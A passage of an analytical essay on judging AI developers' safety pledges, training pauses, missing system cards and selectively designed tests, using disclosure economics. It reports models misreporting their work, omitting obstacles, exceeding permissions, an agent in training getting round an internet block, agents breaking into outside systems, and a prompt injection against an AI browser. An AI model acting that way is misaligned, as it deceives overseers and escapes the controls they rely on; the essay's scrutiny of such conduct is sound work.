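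If that is right, a pause by one company is a poor signal, because a careful developer may find it more painful than a careless one does. Both lose revenue, but only the careful developer also worries about what its rivals will do in its absence. But the argument depends on the developer's own estimate that it is safer than its rivals, and a careless developer can make the same estimate and may believe it.

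A safety pledge is less credible if the developer can later withdraw it. Suppose a developer gains 10 in reputation by pledging to pause. Two years later, it would lose 20 by pausing but only 5, in trust, by withdrawing the pledge. It withdraws and is still 5 ahead. A careless developer that foresees this will make the pledge too, so readers learn nothing from it. The penalty for withdrawal would have to be above 10 to deter the careless developer from pledging, and above 20 to make any developer go through with the pause.

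A developer that writes its own policy can keep the penalty low by changing the terms before they require a pause, without ever breaking its word. Anthropic had already done something like this when it dismissed its 2023 promise about the fourth safety level as outdated. But it changed its policy publicly in February 2026, and readers who compare the two versions can see that it dropped its promise to stop regardless of what its rivals do. Knowing this is more useful to them than a pledge the company did not intend to keep. The company's prospectus, eight months later, was consistent with this change. thezvi concluded from it that Anthropic would not slow AI development on its own, and that it expected to lose to rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI.

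Some promises are too vague for anyone to show that the developer has broken them. Amodei wrote in his November essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. thezvi found no explanation of how the company would discover this. On the same day, OpenAI declared that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that OpenAI gave no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement. Neither promise constrains the company much, because each company decides for itself whether the condition has been met.

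### The launch OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI made a more tangible sacrifice when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. It confirmed the decision on September 28, 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to exceed its permissions without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes the trade-off OpenAI faced in wanting a model that would persist with difficult tasks but would not press on without authorisation.

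The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products, so OpenAI gave up a prominent launch as well as some sales. But customers still had GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. OpenAI therefore probably lost weeks of extra revenue from a better model, a modest but real cost for a company in a close race.

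A developer with no interest in catastrophic risk might also have held the model back, because it would still have had to weigh customer complaints against sales. Firms that let a model write software unattended don't want it to exceed its instructions and then misreport what it did. Shelving the model would have been a stronger signal if the fault had been one that customers don't notice, such as a willingness to help strangers make weapons, because the developer would have had less commercial reason to do it.

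OpenAI was also under pressure at the time. Mint reports that on September 20 an agent in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI disclosed the incident on September 25 and halted training, evaluation and tool use with its most powerful models until it had better precautions. It said the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, but launching an agent that used tools unsafely a few weeks later would still have been awkward.

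Similar doubts surround the training pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced over the summer. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry attributed them to a letter from staff. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, welcomed the pauses but asked that next time the companies act "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events". If a developer stops only after an accident or a staff protest, outsiders learn that it responds to pressure, but not whether it would have stopped otherwise.

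Anyone could see that GPT-6.1 Astra did not launch in October, but the reasons are harder to check. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the newspaper did not identify the evaluations. Britain's AI Security Institute had found the earlier GPT-6 Astra more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. This outside evidence makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible, but it concerns a different model.

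The later release of GPT-6.2 Astra makes OpenAI's standard harder to judge. The model tends to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work, which resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. The new model may have been much better than GPT-6.1, or OpenAI may have become less strict. Published results for GPT-6.1 would help settle which.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

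Amodei presented Anthropic's next step as the proactive kind that Roon had asked for. On November 30, 2026, he announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard.

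Perhaps no single incident prompted Anthropic to delay training its latest model, but there had been many. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed since July, all by their own models. Each of these companies had reason to show the public that it was acting on security.

Amodei argued that six weeks is a substantial sacrifice when the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also gave up some work on new capabilities. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees were moving from such work to projects in areas including alignment. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, the delay helped the company find and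 fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic had also delayed full internal use of one advanced model and paused the general release of new ones.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks the six-week delay will slow progress by much less than six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) relies on a model in which dangerous capabilities arrive a median of two to three days later, because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. He suspects the true figure is slightly higher.

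This estimate measures the delay's effect on the world, whereas Spence's condition concerns its cost to Anthropic. A delay that made nobody safer would still be a signal if the developer lost a lot of money on it. But Anthropic sells capable models, so setting back its capabilities by only a few days may not reduce its sales much either. The move of more than 100 staff is harder to dismiss, because a developer that cared little about safety would lose their work on capabilities and gain little it valued.

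Any developer, careful or not, benefits from better protection against theft, since a stolen model can end up with a competitor. Anthropic disclosed in its October 26 prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the stated purpose was to protect the weights and the company's intellectual property. Anthropic warned investors that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. In the November essay, Amodei added alignment as a reason for the delay and presented it as an example for the industry.

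Tech Trenches stresses this change of emphasis. The delay was presented as a risk to investors before the shares were listed, and as evidence of leadership eleven days after the listing, in an essay published on a day when the share price rose. Meanwhile, Anthropic had kept launching products, including Fable 5.2 ten days before the listing. Tech Trenches also compares the delay with an earlier, longer one. Amodei had written in October that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead. He mentioned that sacrifice only in a post on X, long after the event.

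The prospectus gives Anthropic's account some support. False statements to investors carry legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. The filing also shows that the company made the decision before it went public, when it had reason to avoid alarming investors. But outsiders never saw the original schedule. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, a reader called Archimedes asks whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use the time and computing power for later stages of training. Another reader, Jacob Young, replies that an employee would expose a fake pause. That would make lying risky, but an employee would have little to expose if the pause were real and merely convenient.

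Anthropic has committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and Global News attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors.

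How much progress Anthropic loses by waiting depends on how much the new model would have sped up its research. If the new model makes research 10% faster than the old one does, a 14-day wait loses 1.4 days of progress. If it makes research 50% faster, the wait loses 7 days. The loss recurs with each new model, which makes it an instalment cost, and it grows as AI becomes better at AI research. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the rule throughout that period, AI would take over all AI research about two weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

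The rule would heavily burden a careless developer that obeyed it, but not one that could break it unnoticed. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and that Amodei does not say whether anyone checks the 14 days or publishes a log of how staff use the model. Evaluators working inside the company could do both. Until someone does, readers have only Anthropic's word that it is following the rule.

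The six-week delay may become more informative in January. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. A natural gap between training runs could explain a six-week delay more easily than one of several months. Anthropic alone will decide whether its progress is sufficient, and it has not disclosed its standard.

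## What silence tells a reader

A developer can also publish nothing. Readers can still learn from the silence, because a developer with good results would usually want to publish them. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that rational readers will assume withheld results are as bad as they could be. Economists call this argument unraveling.

### Why silence should not work

Suppose five developers have each tested a model for safety, and the models scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 out of 100. Each developer can publish its score or withhold it, but cannot fake it. Customers know the five scores but not which developer has which, and they pay more for a model they believe is safer.

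Suppose five developers have scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. If all five stay silent, customers assume that each model has the average score of 50. The developers with 90 and 70 do better by publishing. A silent developer must now have 50, 30 or 10, an average of 30, so the developer with 50 publishes too. That leaves an average of 20, so the developer with 30 publishes. The last developer gains nothing by publishing, but customers can work out from its silence that its score is 10.

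The same happens with any number of developers. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, customers first value a silent developer at 0.5, then at 0.25 once the better half have published, then at 0.125, and so on towards zero. Customers end up knowing every score, although no law requires anyone to publish.

The unraveling argument has four premises: readers know that the developer has evidence, publishing is free, nobody can fake the evidence, and readers draw the right conclusion from silence. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that unraveling fails when readers are unsure how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove that it has none.

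All four premises are doubtful for AI. Outsiders rarely know which tests a developer ran, especially for a minor release. Publishing takes staff time, and it can help rivals, attackers and opposing lawyers. Inventing a score is risky once others can run the same test, but a developer can choose which true results to report. Readers may not think about what is missing.

The example also depends on every developer wanting to look safer. If investors see danger as a sign of capability, a developer may have a reason to withhold reassuring results, which makes silence harder to interpret.

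### When publishing is expensive

Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) dropped the assumption that disclosure is free. Suppose safety is again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and publishing costs a developer 0.1. Call the score at which a developer has no preference between publishing and silence *t*. Publishing brings this developer *t* − 0.1. The silent developers are those with scores between 0 and *t*, so readers value them at *t*/2. The two are equal when *t* is 0.2. For any cost *c* up to 0.5,

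t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c

A fifth of developers therefore stay silent, and readers value them at 0.1 instead of zero. Readers still take silence as a bad sign, but they no longer assume the worst. If publishing costs 0.5, no developer gains by doing it, so readers learn nothing from silence.

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) show in *Random Disclosure Costs* that unraveling can lead to full disclosure despite a fixed cost if very bad outcomes are common enough. Readers then expect such bad results from a silent developer that even one with poor results will bear this cost to show that they are not disastrous.

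### When there may be nothing to publish

In the models of Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988), disclosure costs nothing, but readers don't know whether the evidence exists. A developer with bad results can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one that has no results.

In Dye's model, a developer has test results with probability *q*, and one without results cannot prove it. Developers with results publish if their score is above a threshold *t*. The silent developers are a mixture. A share 1 − *q* of all developers have no results and an average safety of ½. A further share *q* × *t* have results below the threshold and an average safety of *t*/2. At the threshold, a developer must do equally well by publishing its score and by accepting what readers assume about silent developers:

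[(1 − q) × ½ + q × t × t/2] / [(1 − q) + q × t] = t

Solving for *t* gives

t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q

If half of developers have results, the threshold is 0.41. Out of 100 developers, 50 have no results to publish and about 21 hide results below the threshold. The 50 average 0.50 and the 21 average 0.21, so the 71 silent developers average 0.41, and readers assume that value for each of them.

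| Chance that a developer has results | Threshold for publishing | Developers that stay silent | Silent developers that are hiding results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |

A duty to test makes silence a worse sign about a developer's safety, if readers know about the duty and believe developers obey it. If the duty raises the chance that a developer has results from 50% to 90%, readers' estimate of a silent developer's safety falls from 0.41 to 0.24. More developers then publish their results, even if the duty doesn't require them to.

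Bertomeu and colleagues give a formula for how cost and uncertainty can work together. When half of developers hold results, a publishing cost of 0.1 raises the threshold from 0.41 to 0.52. Some developers with slightly safer models than average then stay silent, so a reader who assumes that every silent developer has something terrible to hide will often be wrong.

In their own model, Bertomeu and colleagues treat both obstacles as a private cost of disclosure that varies from company to company. A company with nothing to disclose has an infinite cost. They fitted the model to managers' earnings forecasts and estimated that costs were high on average and varied widely. Managers also published many negative surprises, which the older models rule out because in them no company below the threshold publishes.

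AI developers publish bad news too, as OpenAI did when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. If publishing safety reports is harder for some developers than for others, a missing report is more suspicious from a developer that routinely publishes them than from a start-up that never has. The established developer has already shown that it can publish them.

### Readers who trust silence too much

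Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the unraveling argument in the laboratory. A sender with private information could reveal or withhold it, and a receiver then acted on what the receiver had learned. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Senders predicted the receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions.

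A few trusting readers can protect many silent developers. Return to the case in which every developer has results and publishing is free, and suppose that half of readers take a silent developer to be average, at 0.5, while the rest reason correctly. If a developer cares about the average opinion, the threshold satisfies

t = ½ × 0.5 + ½ × t/2, which gives t = ⅓

A third of developers now stay silent. Their true average is 0.17, but the trusting readers value them at 0.5. If all readers reasoned correctly, no developer could gain by staying silent.

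AI customers get little feedback, since they may never learn what a developer's unpublished tests showed. Food buyers face a similar problem. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) cites research in which makers of more nutritious products used voluntary labels and makers of less nutritious ones often did not. The economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. For AI, a regulator could do this by listing which reports the developer of each major model has and has not published.

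### Two launches without a system card

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported on April 9 that the model still had no system card. In 2023, Google had committed to the White House to publish safety reports for every major release more powerful than the state of the art. A spokesperson told the reporters that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", an answer the company had first given a week earlier.

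xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card. It had not joined the White House commitments, but it had signed the ones made in Seoul. Today Headline, which carried a Fortune story on the release, reports that xAI did not answer questions about whether a card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

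Google and Hendrycks said that they had tested their models, so they could no longer use the most innocent explanation for silence, which is having no results to report. In Dye's model, a reader who believes them should set *q* at 1 and assume the worst about any undisclosed results. If the reader doubts that xAI tested thoroughly, they would be less certain that it was hiding bad results, but would have reason to worry about the inadequate testing.

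Unlike xAI, Google responded by promising a report. Such a promise gives readers a reason to wait before they judge, but it becomes less convincing each week and doesn't help customers who have already adopted the model. OpenAI had similarly released its Deep Research tool weeks before the system card.

*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* describes a 2014 model of companies disclosing their performance over time, in which investors read a later report more favourably than an earlier one. A system card has a natural deadline at launch, because that is when customers start to rely on the AI model.

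Google might have cited commercial secrecy, since the Seoul commitments allow a company to withhold information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details out of proportion to the benefit to society. But they also call for the company to share more detailed information with its home government. Nolan and Kahn asked Google whether it had submitted the model to the British or American government testers and got no direct answer. Confirming that it had would have revealed no trade secrets and made the missing card less worrying.

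Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's lack of reporting "reckless". He works for a competitor, but he also pointed to behaviour that anyone could check. Users had found that Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions, which they might have learned earlier from a system card.

### Counting the missing reports

Readers expected cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, so they noticed when there were none. Many other products attract no such attention. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used or otherwise prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. The researchers started with 95 candidates and kept those that could act with little supervision, were open to the public and could handle general tasks. They searched public documents for 45 items of information about each agent. Developers had four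 weeks to correct the entries but commented substantively on only four of the 30.

Of the 30 agents Staufer and colleagues examined, only four had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information on outside testing for 23. Nine agents had published results from capability tests. Publishing test results is therefore not too difficult in general, though good capability scores attract customers in a way that safety scores may not.

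Most of these agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which often have cards of their own. An agent's tools, memory and permissions also affect what it can do, even if a developer might reasonably think it does not need to repeat the model's tests. Perplexity's Comet, an AI browser, acts with almost no supervision, and Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of it. In 2025 security researchers showed that text on a malicious web page could make Comet follow commands. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, 13 of the 30 agents operated at the highest levels of autonomy, and only four of those had published safety evaluations of the agent itself.

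The research firm SemiAnalysis found even fewer safety results among Chinese models. It reviewed 857 models that nine companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of them. Nine of those 31 had results available by launch. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

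These figures depend on how SemiAnalysis counted. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that the sample contained 741 product models and 116 research models. To count a model, SemiAnalysis required a number or a substantive finding on a subject such as harmful output, privacy or dangerous capabilities. It did not accept a general statement that a company had tested a model, and it did not extend a flagship model's result to other sizes and versions. A developer that released one model in six sizes and published results only for the largest would score one out of six.

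SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies, since companies name and divide their models differently. It also gave no comparable figure for American developers, so the count does not show how much worse the Chinese record is. But the way it treated model sizes cannot fully explain the figures, because no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

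The Chinese government may know about a company's safety practices even when the company publishes nothing. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* covers the December 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute found no public safety framework at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, but its reviewers thought China's binding rules on labelling content and reporting incidents made Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones in some respects.

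In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked for any public acknowledgement of an AI risk by the world's largest listed companies, a much lower bar than a published test result. Most of these companies use AI but do not build general-purpose models. The study covered the 100 largest and a random 100 from the next 900, using 539 documents that included an annual report from each company. A language model compared the relevant passages with a list of 24 risks, and people checked each classification.

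Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues estimated the share among the largest 1,000 at 62%, plus or minus 8 points. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, eleven acknowledged that AI could discriminate, but only two that it could act against human goals. The study left out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which were not listed companies, so its results are better evidence about businesses that buy AI than about the developers that publish the best-known system cards.

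Saeri and colleagues point out that, because so many companies are silent, outsiders cannot tell one that manages AI risks well from one that does nothing. They add that a company that discloses gets little credit and may attract criticism. Unraveling starts when good companies gain by separating themselves from silent ones. If the criticism outweighs the credit, even a company with a good record has little reason to disclose first.

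### Changes nobody announced

A developer can also revise a published document without telling readers what changed. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and what each developer told readers about the revisions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of successive versions, and counted a change as silent unless the developer's own account identified both the change and its direction.

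By this standard, 64% of the important changes were silent. The figure falls to 30% if a vague mention of the subject is enough. Developers were silent on 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. A language model did the first round of coding, and Zhu reviewed about a third of the entries individually. No second person coded them independently, so the results depend heavily on Zhu's definitions and judgement.

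The gap between 70% and 52% is wide enough to matter, but silence about one change is only weak evidence that the change was a weakening. It multiplies the odds of a weakening by 70/52, or about 1.35. A reader who first thought a weakening was 67% likely (odds of 2 to 1) would raise that to about 73%.

Unlike hidden test results, these changes are visible to anyone who compares the two versions, but the comparison takes time. Since version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has made it quicker by publishing a marked-up copy with each revision. xAI published no account of any of the four revisions to its framework.

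### Incidents and the people who discover them

Silence about accidents works differently from silence about tests, because a developer with no accident has nothing to report. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a developer had a serious incident last month, and that it would hide half of such incidents. If it says nothing, the probability that it had one is

P(incident | silence) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 5%

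Here, silence slightly lowers a reader's estimate of the chance that an incident occurred, even though the developer hides half of its incidents. Even if it hid them all, silence would leave that estimate at 10%. Readers therefore cannot put much pressure on a developer by becoming more suspicious, and disclosure depends more on whether someone else might find out about the incident.

In 2026 Hugging Face and Transluce both found out about break-ins by OpenAI's agents and made them public. Australia announced in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal, according to the Indian Express.

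If a developer loses 10 by disclosing an incident and 30 by being caught hiding one, it should disclose when the chance of discovery is above one in three. Silence is therefore less reassuring about a model deceiving its own developer during training, which may have no outside witness, than about a break-in at another company, which the victim may notice. But developers do sometimes disclose what outsiders might have missed, as OpenAI did five days after an agent it was training reached a public chatbot.

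### Trade secrets and untested models

Developers have real reasons to withhold some information. A full account of a test may reveal trade secrets that help rivals copy a training method, and details of a biology test may help someone build a weapon. But these risks better explain missing details than a missing report, because a developer can state which dangers it tested for, and whether the model crossed a threshold, without describing the prompts. Saeri and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary companies, which can acknowledge that their AI systems may have security flaws without describing their defences.

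The excuse that nobody tested the model needs more scrutiny. Dye's model treats having results as a matter of luck, but a developer decides whether to run a test. With *q* at 50%, readers value a silent developer at 0.41. A developer that tests can publish a score above 0.41 and hide one below it, which gives it an average value of

0.41 × 0.41 + (1 − 0.41²)/2 ≈ 0.59

Testing is therefore worth about 0.17 (before rounding) even to a developer that cares only about appearances. If the test costs less than that, a rational developer runs it, and readers should doubt a developer's claim that it has no results.

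A developer's claim that it has not tested a model is more plausible for a small research model, since a full set of tests may cost more than the model will ever earn. The claim is also plausible, though less innocent, if a bad result would oblige the developer to add expensive safeguards. The developer may then prefer not to know the result, but a duty to test removes that choice.

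## How a truthful report can mislead

A developer that publishes every result of its model's tests can still steer its readers, because it chose the tests. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who must report the full outcome of an investigation to a judge but chooses which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to order. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, even though she is rational and knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

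### Choosing the test

Suppose 60 of every 100 models are safe, and a customer adopts a model only if it is at least 80% likely to be safe. Without a test, the customer adopts none of them. With a perfect test, the customer adopts the 60 safe ones. The developer can sell more with a weaker test that passes every safe model and a share *u* of unsafe ones. The weakest test that still satisfies the customer has

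0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × u) = 0.8, which gives u = 0.375

This test passes all 60 safe models and 15 of the 40 unsafe ones. The customer adopts all 75, knowing that 15 are unsafe.

On average, the test does not change the customer's estimate. It has a 75% chance of raising the estimate from 60% to 80% and a 25% chance of lowering it to zero, which averages to 60%. Bayes' rule requires this average to equal the customer's original estimate, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the rule puts no other limit on what a developer can achieve by choosing the test.

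But the customer learns less than from a perfect test, and in this example the information is worth nothing. A customer who requires an 80% chance that a model is safe loses four times as much from an unsafe model as they gain from a safe one. If they adopt the 75 models, they gain 60 from the safe ones and lose 15 × 4 = 60 from the unsafe ones, which is no better than adopting none. With a perfect test, they would have gained 60.

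A customer who could commit to requiring 90% confidence that a model is safe would get a better test, because the developer could then pass only one unsafe model in six, or about 7 instead of 15. If customers were already 85% confident, they would adopt the model without a test, so an informative test could only reduce the developer's sales.

### When readers cannot see the test

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the reader knows which test the sender chose and that the sender cannot fake the result. Medical research comes close to this, because major journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients. But a system card usually describes a test after the developer has seen the result.

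If customers cannot see the test, the developer is tempted to use one that every model passes. Suppose a customer sees only the word "pass" and thinks the test is equally likely to be perfect or worthless. An unsafe model then passes half the time, so a pass raises the customer's estimate that the model is safe to only 75%, which is too low for the customer to adopt it. A developer that did run a perfect test loses 60 sales because it cannot prove that it did, so honest developers have a reason to describe their tests in detail.

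Readers may also worry that managers interfered with the result. In an example from *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a firm reads a central bank's report without knowing whether a political leader dictated it. Suppose a developer's test is perfect, but there is some chance that its managers change any "fail" to a "pass". The customer still adopts models that pass if this chance is 37.5% or less. At 40%, a model that passes has only a 79% chance of being safe, so the developer loses every sale.

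The developer may also know whether its model is safe before it chooses what to show. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) examines a sender who knows the facts and can prove them. This sender can do as well as one who commits to a test in advance only if the test always gives identical cases the same result and nobody gains by revealing more. The 37.5% test fails this condition because it passes some unsafe models and fails others just like them. Without a commitment to that test, developers with safe models would prove their models are safe, and the customer would learn the truth. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) finds a similar result for cheap talk, where claims can't be verified. Apart from special cases, committing in advance helps the sender only if every test that is best for the sender randomly gives identical cases different results.

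A developer that knows the truth can still mislead by testing for only some dangers. Suppose 25 of the 40 unsafe models can break into computers, and the other 15 cannot, but can help someone make a biological weapon. Developers whose models cannot break into computers prove this and publish nothing about biology. The 60 safe models and the 15 biologically dangerous ones pass, so the customer adopts 75 models, as before. Developers with safe models have no reason to prove more, because the customer already adopts them.

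### How hard the testers tried

A model that fails a difficult task may be unable to do it, or the testers may not have brought out its full ability. Bringing out that ability is called elicitation, and it can involve better instructions, software tools, repeated attempts or extra training. A developer that puts little effort into elicitation can truthfully report a low score for a dangerous model.

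Anthropic claimed to have shown that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, could not do software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* argues that Anthropic had drawn out far less than the model's full ability on at least one of the tests. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* makes the same complaint about OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and adds that outsiders lack the information to tell how large the underestimate is.

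The format of a test can also hide an improvement. OpenAI's April 2025 report on o3 used a virology test from the nonprofit SecureBio that asks models to fix problems in laboratory protocols. The models had to pick one correct answer from a list, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so a reader would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format that requires finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

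In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) suggest that scores on the easier format may have reached their limit, so better models could no longer score higher. This may not have been deliberate, since SecureBio published its recommended format after OpenAI's report came out, and OpenAI clearly explained a change it had made to another biology test.

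*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposed STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. Reed and colleagues used it to assess the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three researchers judged each item separately. All three then settled disagreements and invited the companies to object. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of 23 criteria, but each report met far fewer for any single test. None fully described how the testers elicited the model's capabilities, gave a sample question or stated what result would have overturned its conclusion.

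These were among the most detailed reports of their time, so they probably make the industry look better than it is. On the other hand, the companies wrote them before the checklist existed, and all three researchers had helped write the checklist.

A reader can judge the testers' effort by checking which tools and how many attempts they allowed the model, and whether they reported scores at several levels of effort. If the score was still rising when the testers stopped, the model can probably do more than they found.

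### Before or after safeguards

Developers can test a model before or after they add safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. A test without safeguards estimates what someone could do after stealing the model or getting past its restrictions, while a test with them estimates what an ordinary user could do.

Suppose one model can correctly answer 70% of dangerous chemistry questions but complies with only 10% of requests, while another can correctly answer 7% and always complies. If refusals are unrelated to knowledge, each model correctly answers 7% of dangerous requests. A report that gave only that figure would make them look equally safe, but someone who got past the first model's safeguards could get ten times as many correct answers from it as from the second.

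Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, estimated how four models released in 2024 performed with and without safeguards. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models almost never refused. To assess the models with safeguards, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a filter classified as unsafe, and used another language model to judge the responses.

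| Model | Chemistry score | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous if judged only by their chemistry scores, but o1 looks as safe as Claude and Gemini if judged only by compliance. Bowen and colleagues conclude that if a score above 60% is too dangerous, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before any release. OpenAI could offer o1 online if it protected the model from theft. Claude and Gemini might be safe even if anyone could download them.

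Bowen and colleagues stress that the results are illustrative. With 39 requests, 10–15% is only four to six responses, which is too few to rank the three more cautious models. But the gap between them and GPT-4o is much too large to be due to chance.

Bowen and colleagues also reviewed what developers had published. OpenAI compared o1 with and without safeguards in detail. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models for dangerous capabilities, but did not report how often those versions still refused or any results with safeguards. Google wrote that Gemini 1.5 refused more often than earlier models but gave no rates. Meta reported no "meaningful uplift" to malicious users from Llama 3.1, but did not say whether it had tested the model with safeguards.

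A developer might object that one good argument is enough, because if a model lacks the knowledge to do harm, it hardly matters whether it refuses harmful requests. Bowen and colleagues reply that refusal rates still show whether the safeguards will be ready for a more capable model. That is a good reason to publish both results, but it does not make a release unsafe when the developer has shown convincingly that the model lacks the knowledge. The objection is weaker when the developer relies on safeguards, because someone who steals the model may be able to remove them.

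### Which version the developer tested

An accurate result may be for a different model from the one the customer is using. Examples include the mislabelled figures that Anthropic corrected in its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and METR's estimate of the speed-up in Anthropic's research, which did not concern Mythos 5.2. Neither case shows an intention to mislead, but a reader who missed the difference could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

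A model can also become more capable after the test, through further training or better tools. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that seven of twelve companies' frameworks had little or nothing on accounting for such improvements. Microsoft committed to retesting models at least every six months. Readers can check for the exact name of the version tested, the test date and a list of later changes.

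### Thresholds the developer can move

A developer that sets its threshold after seeing the score can pass every model, so a pass is worthless as evidence.

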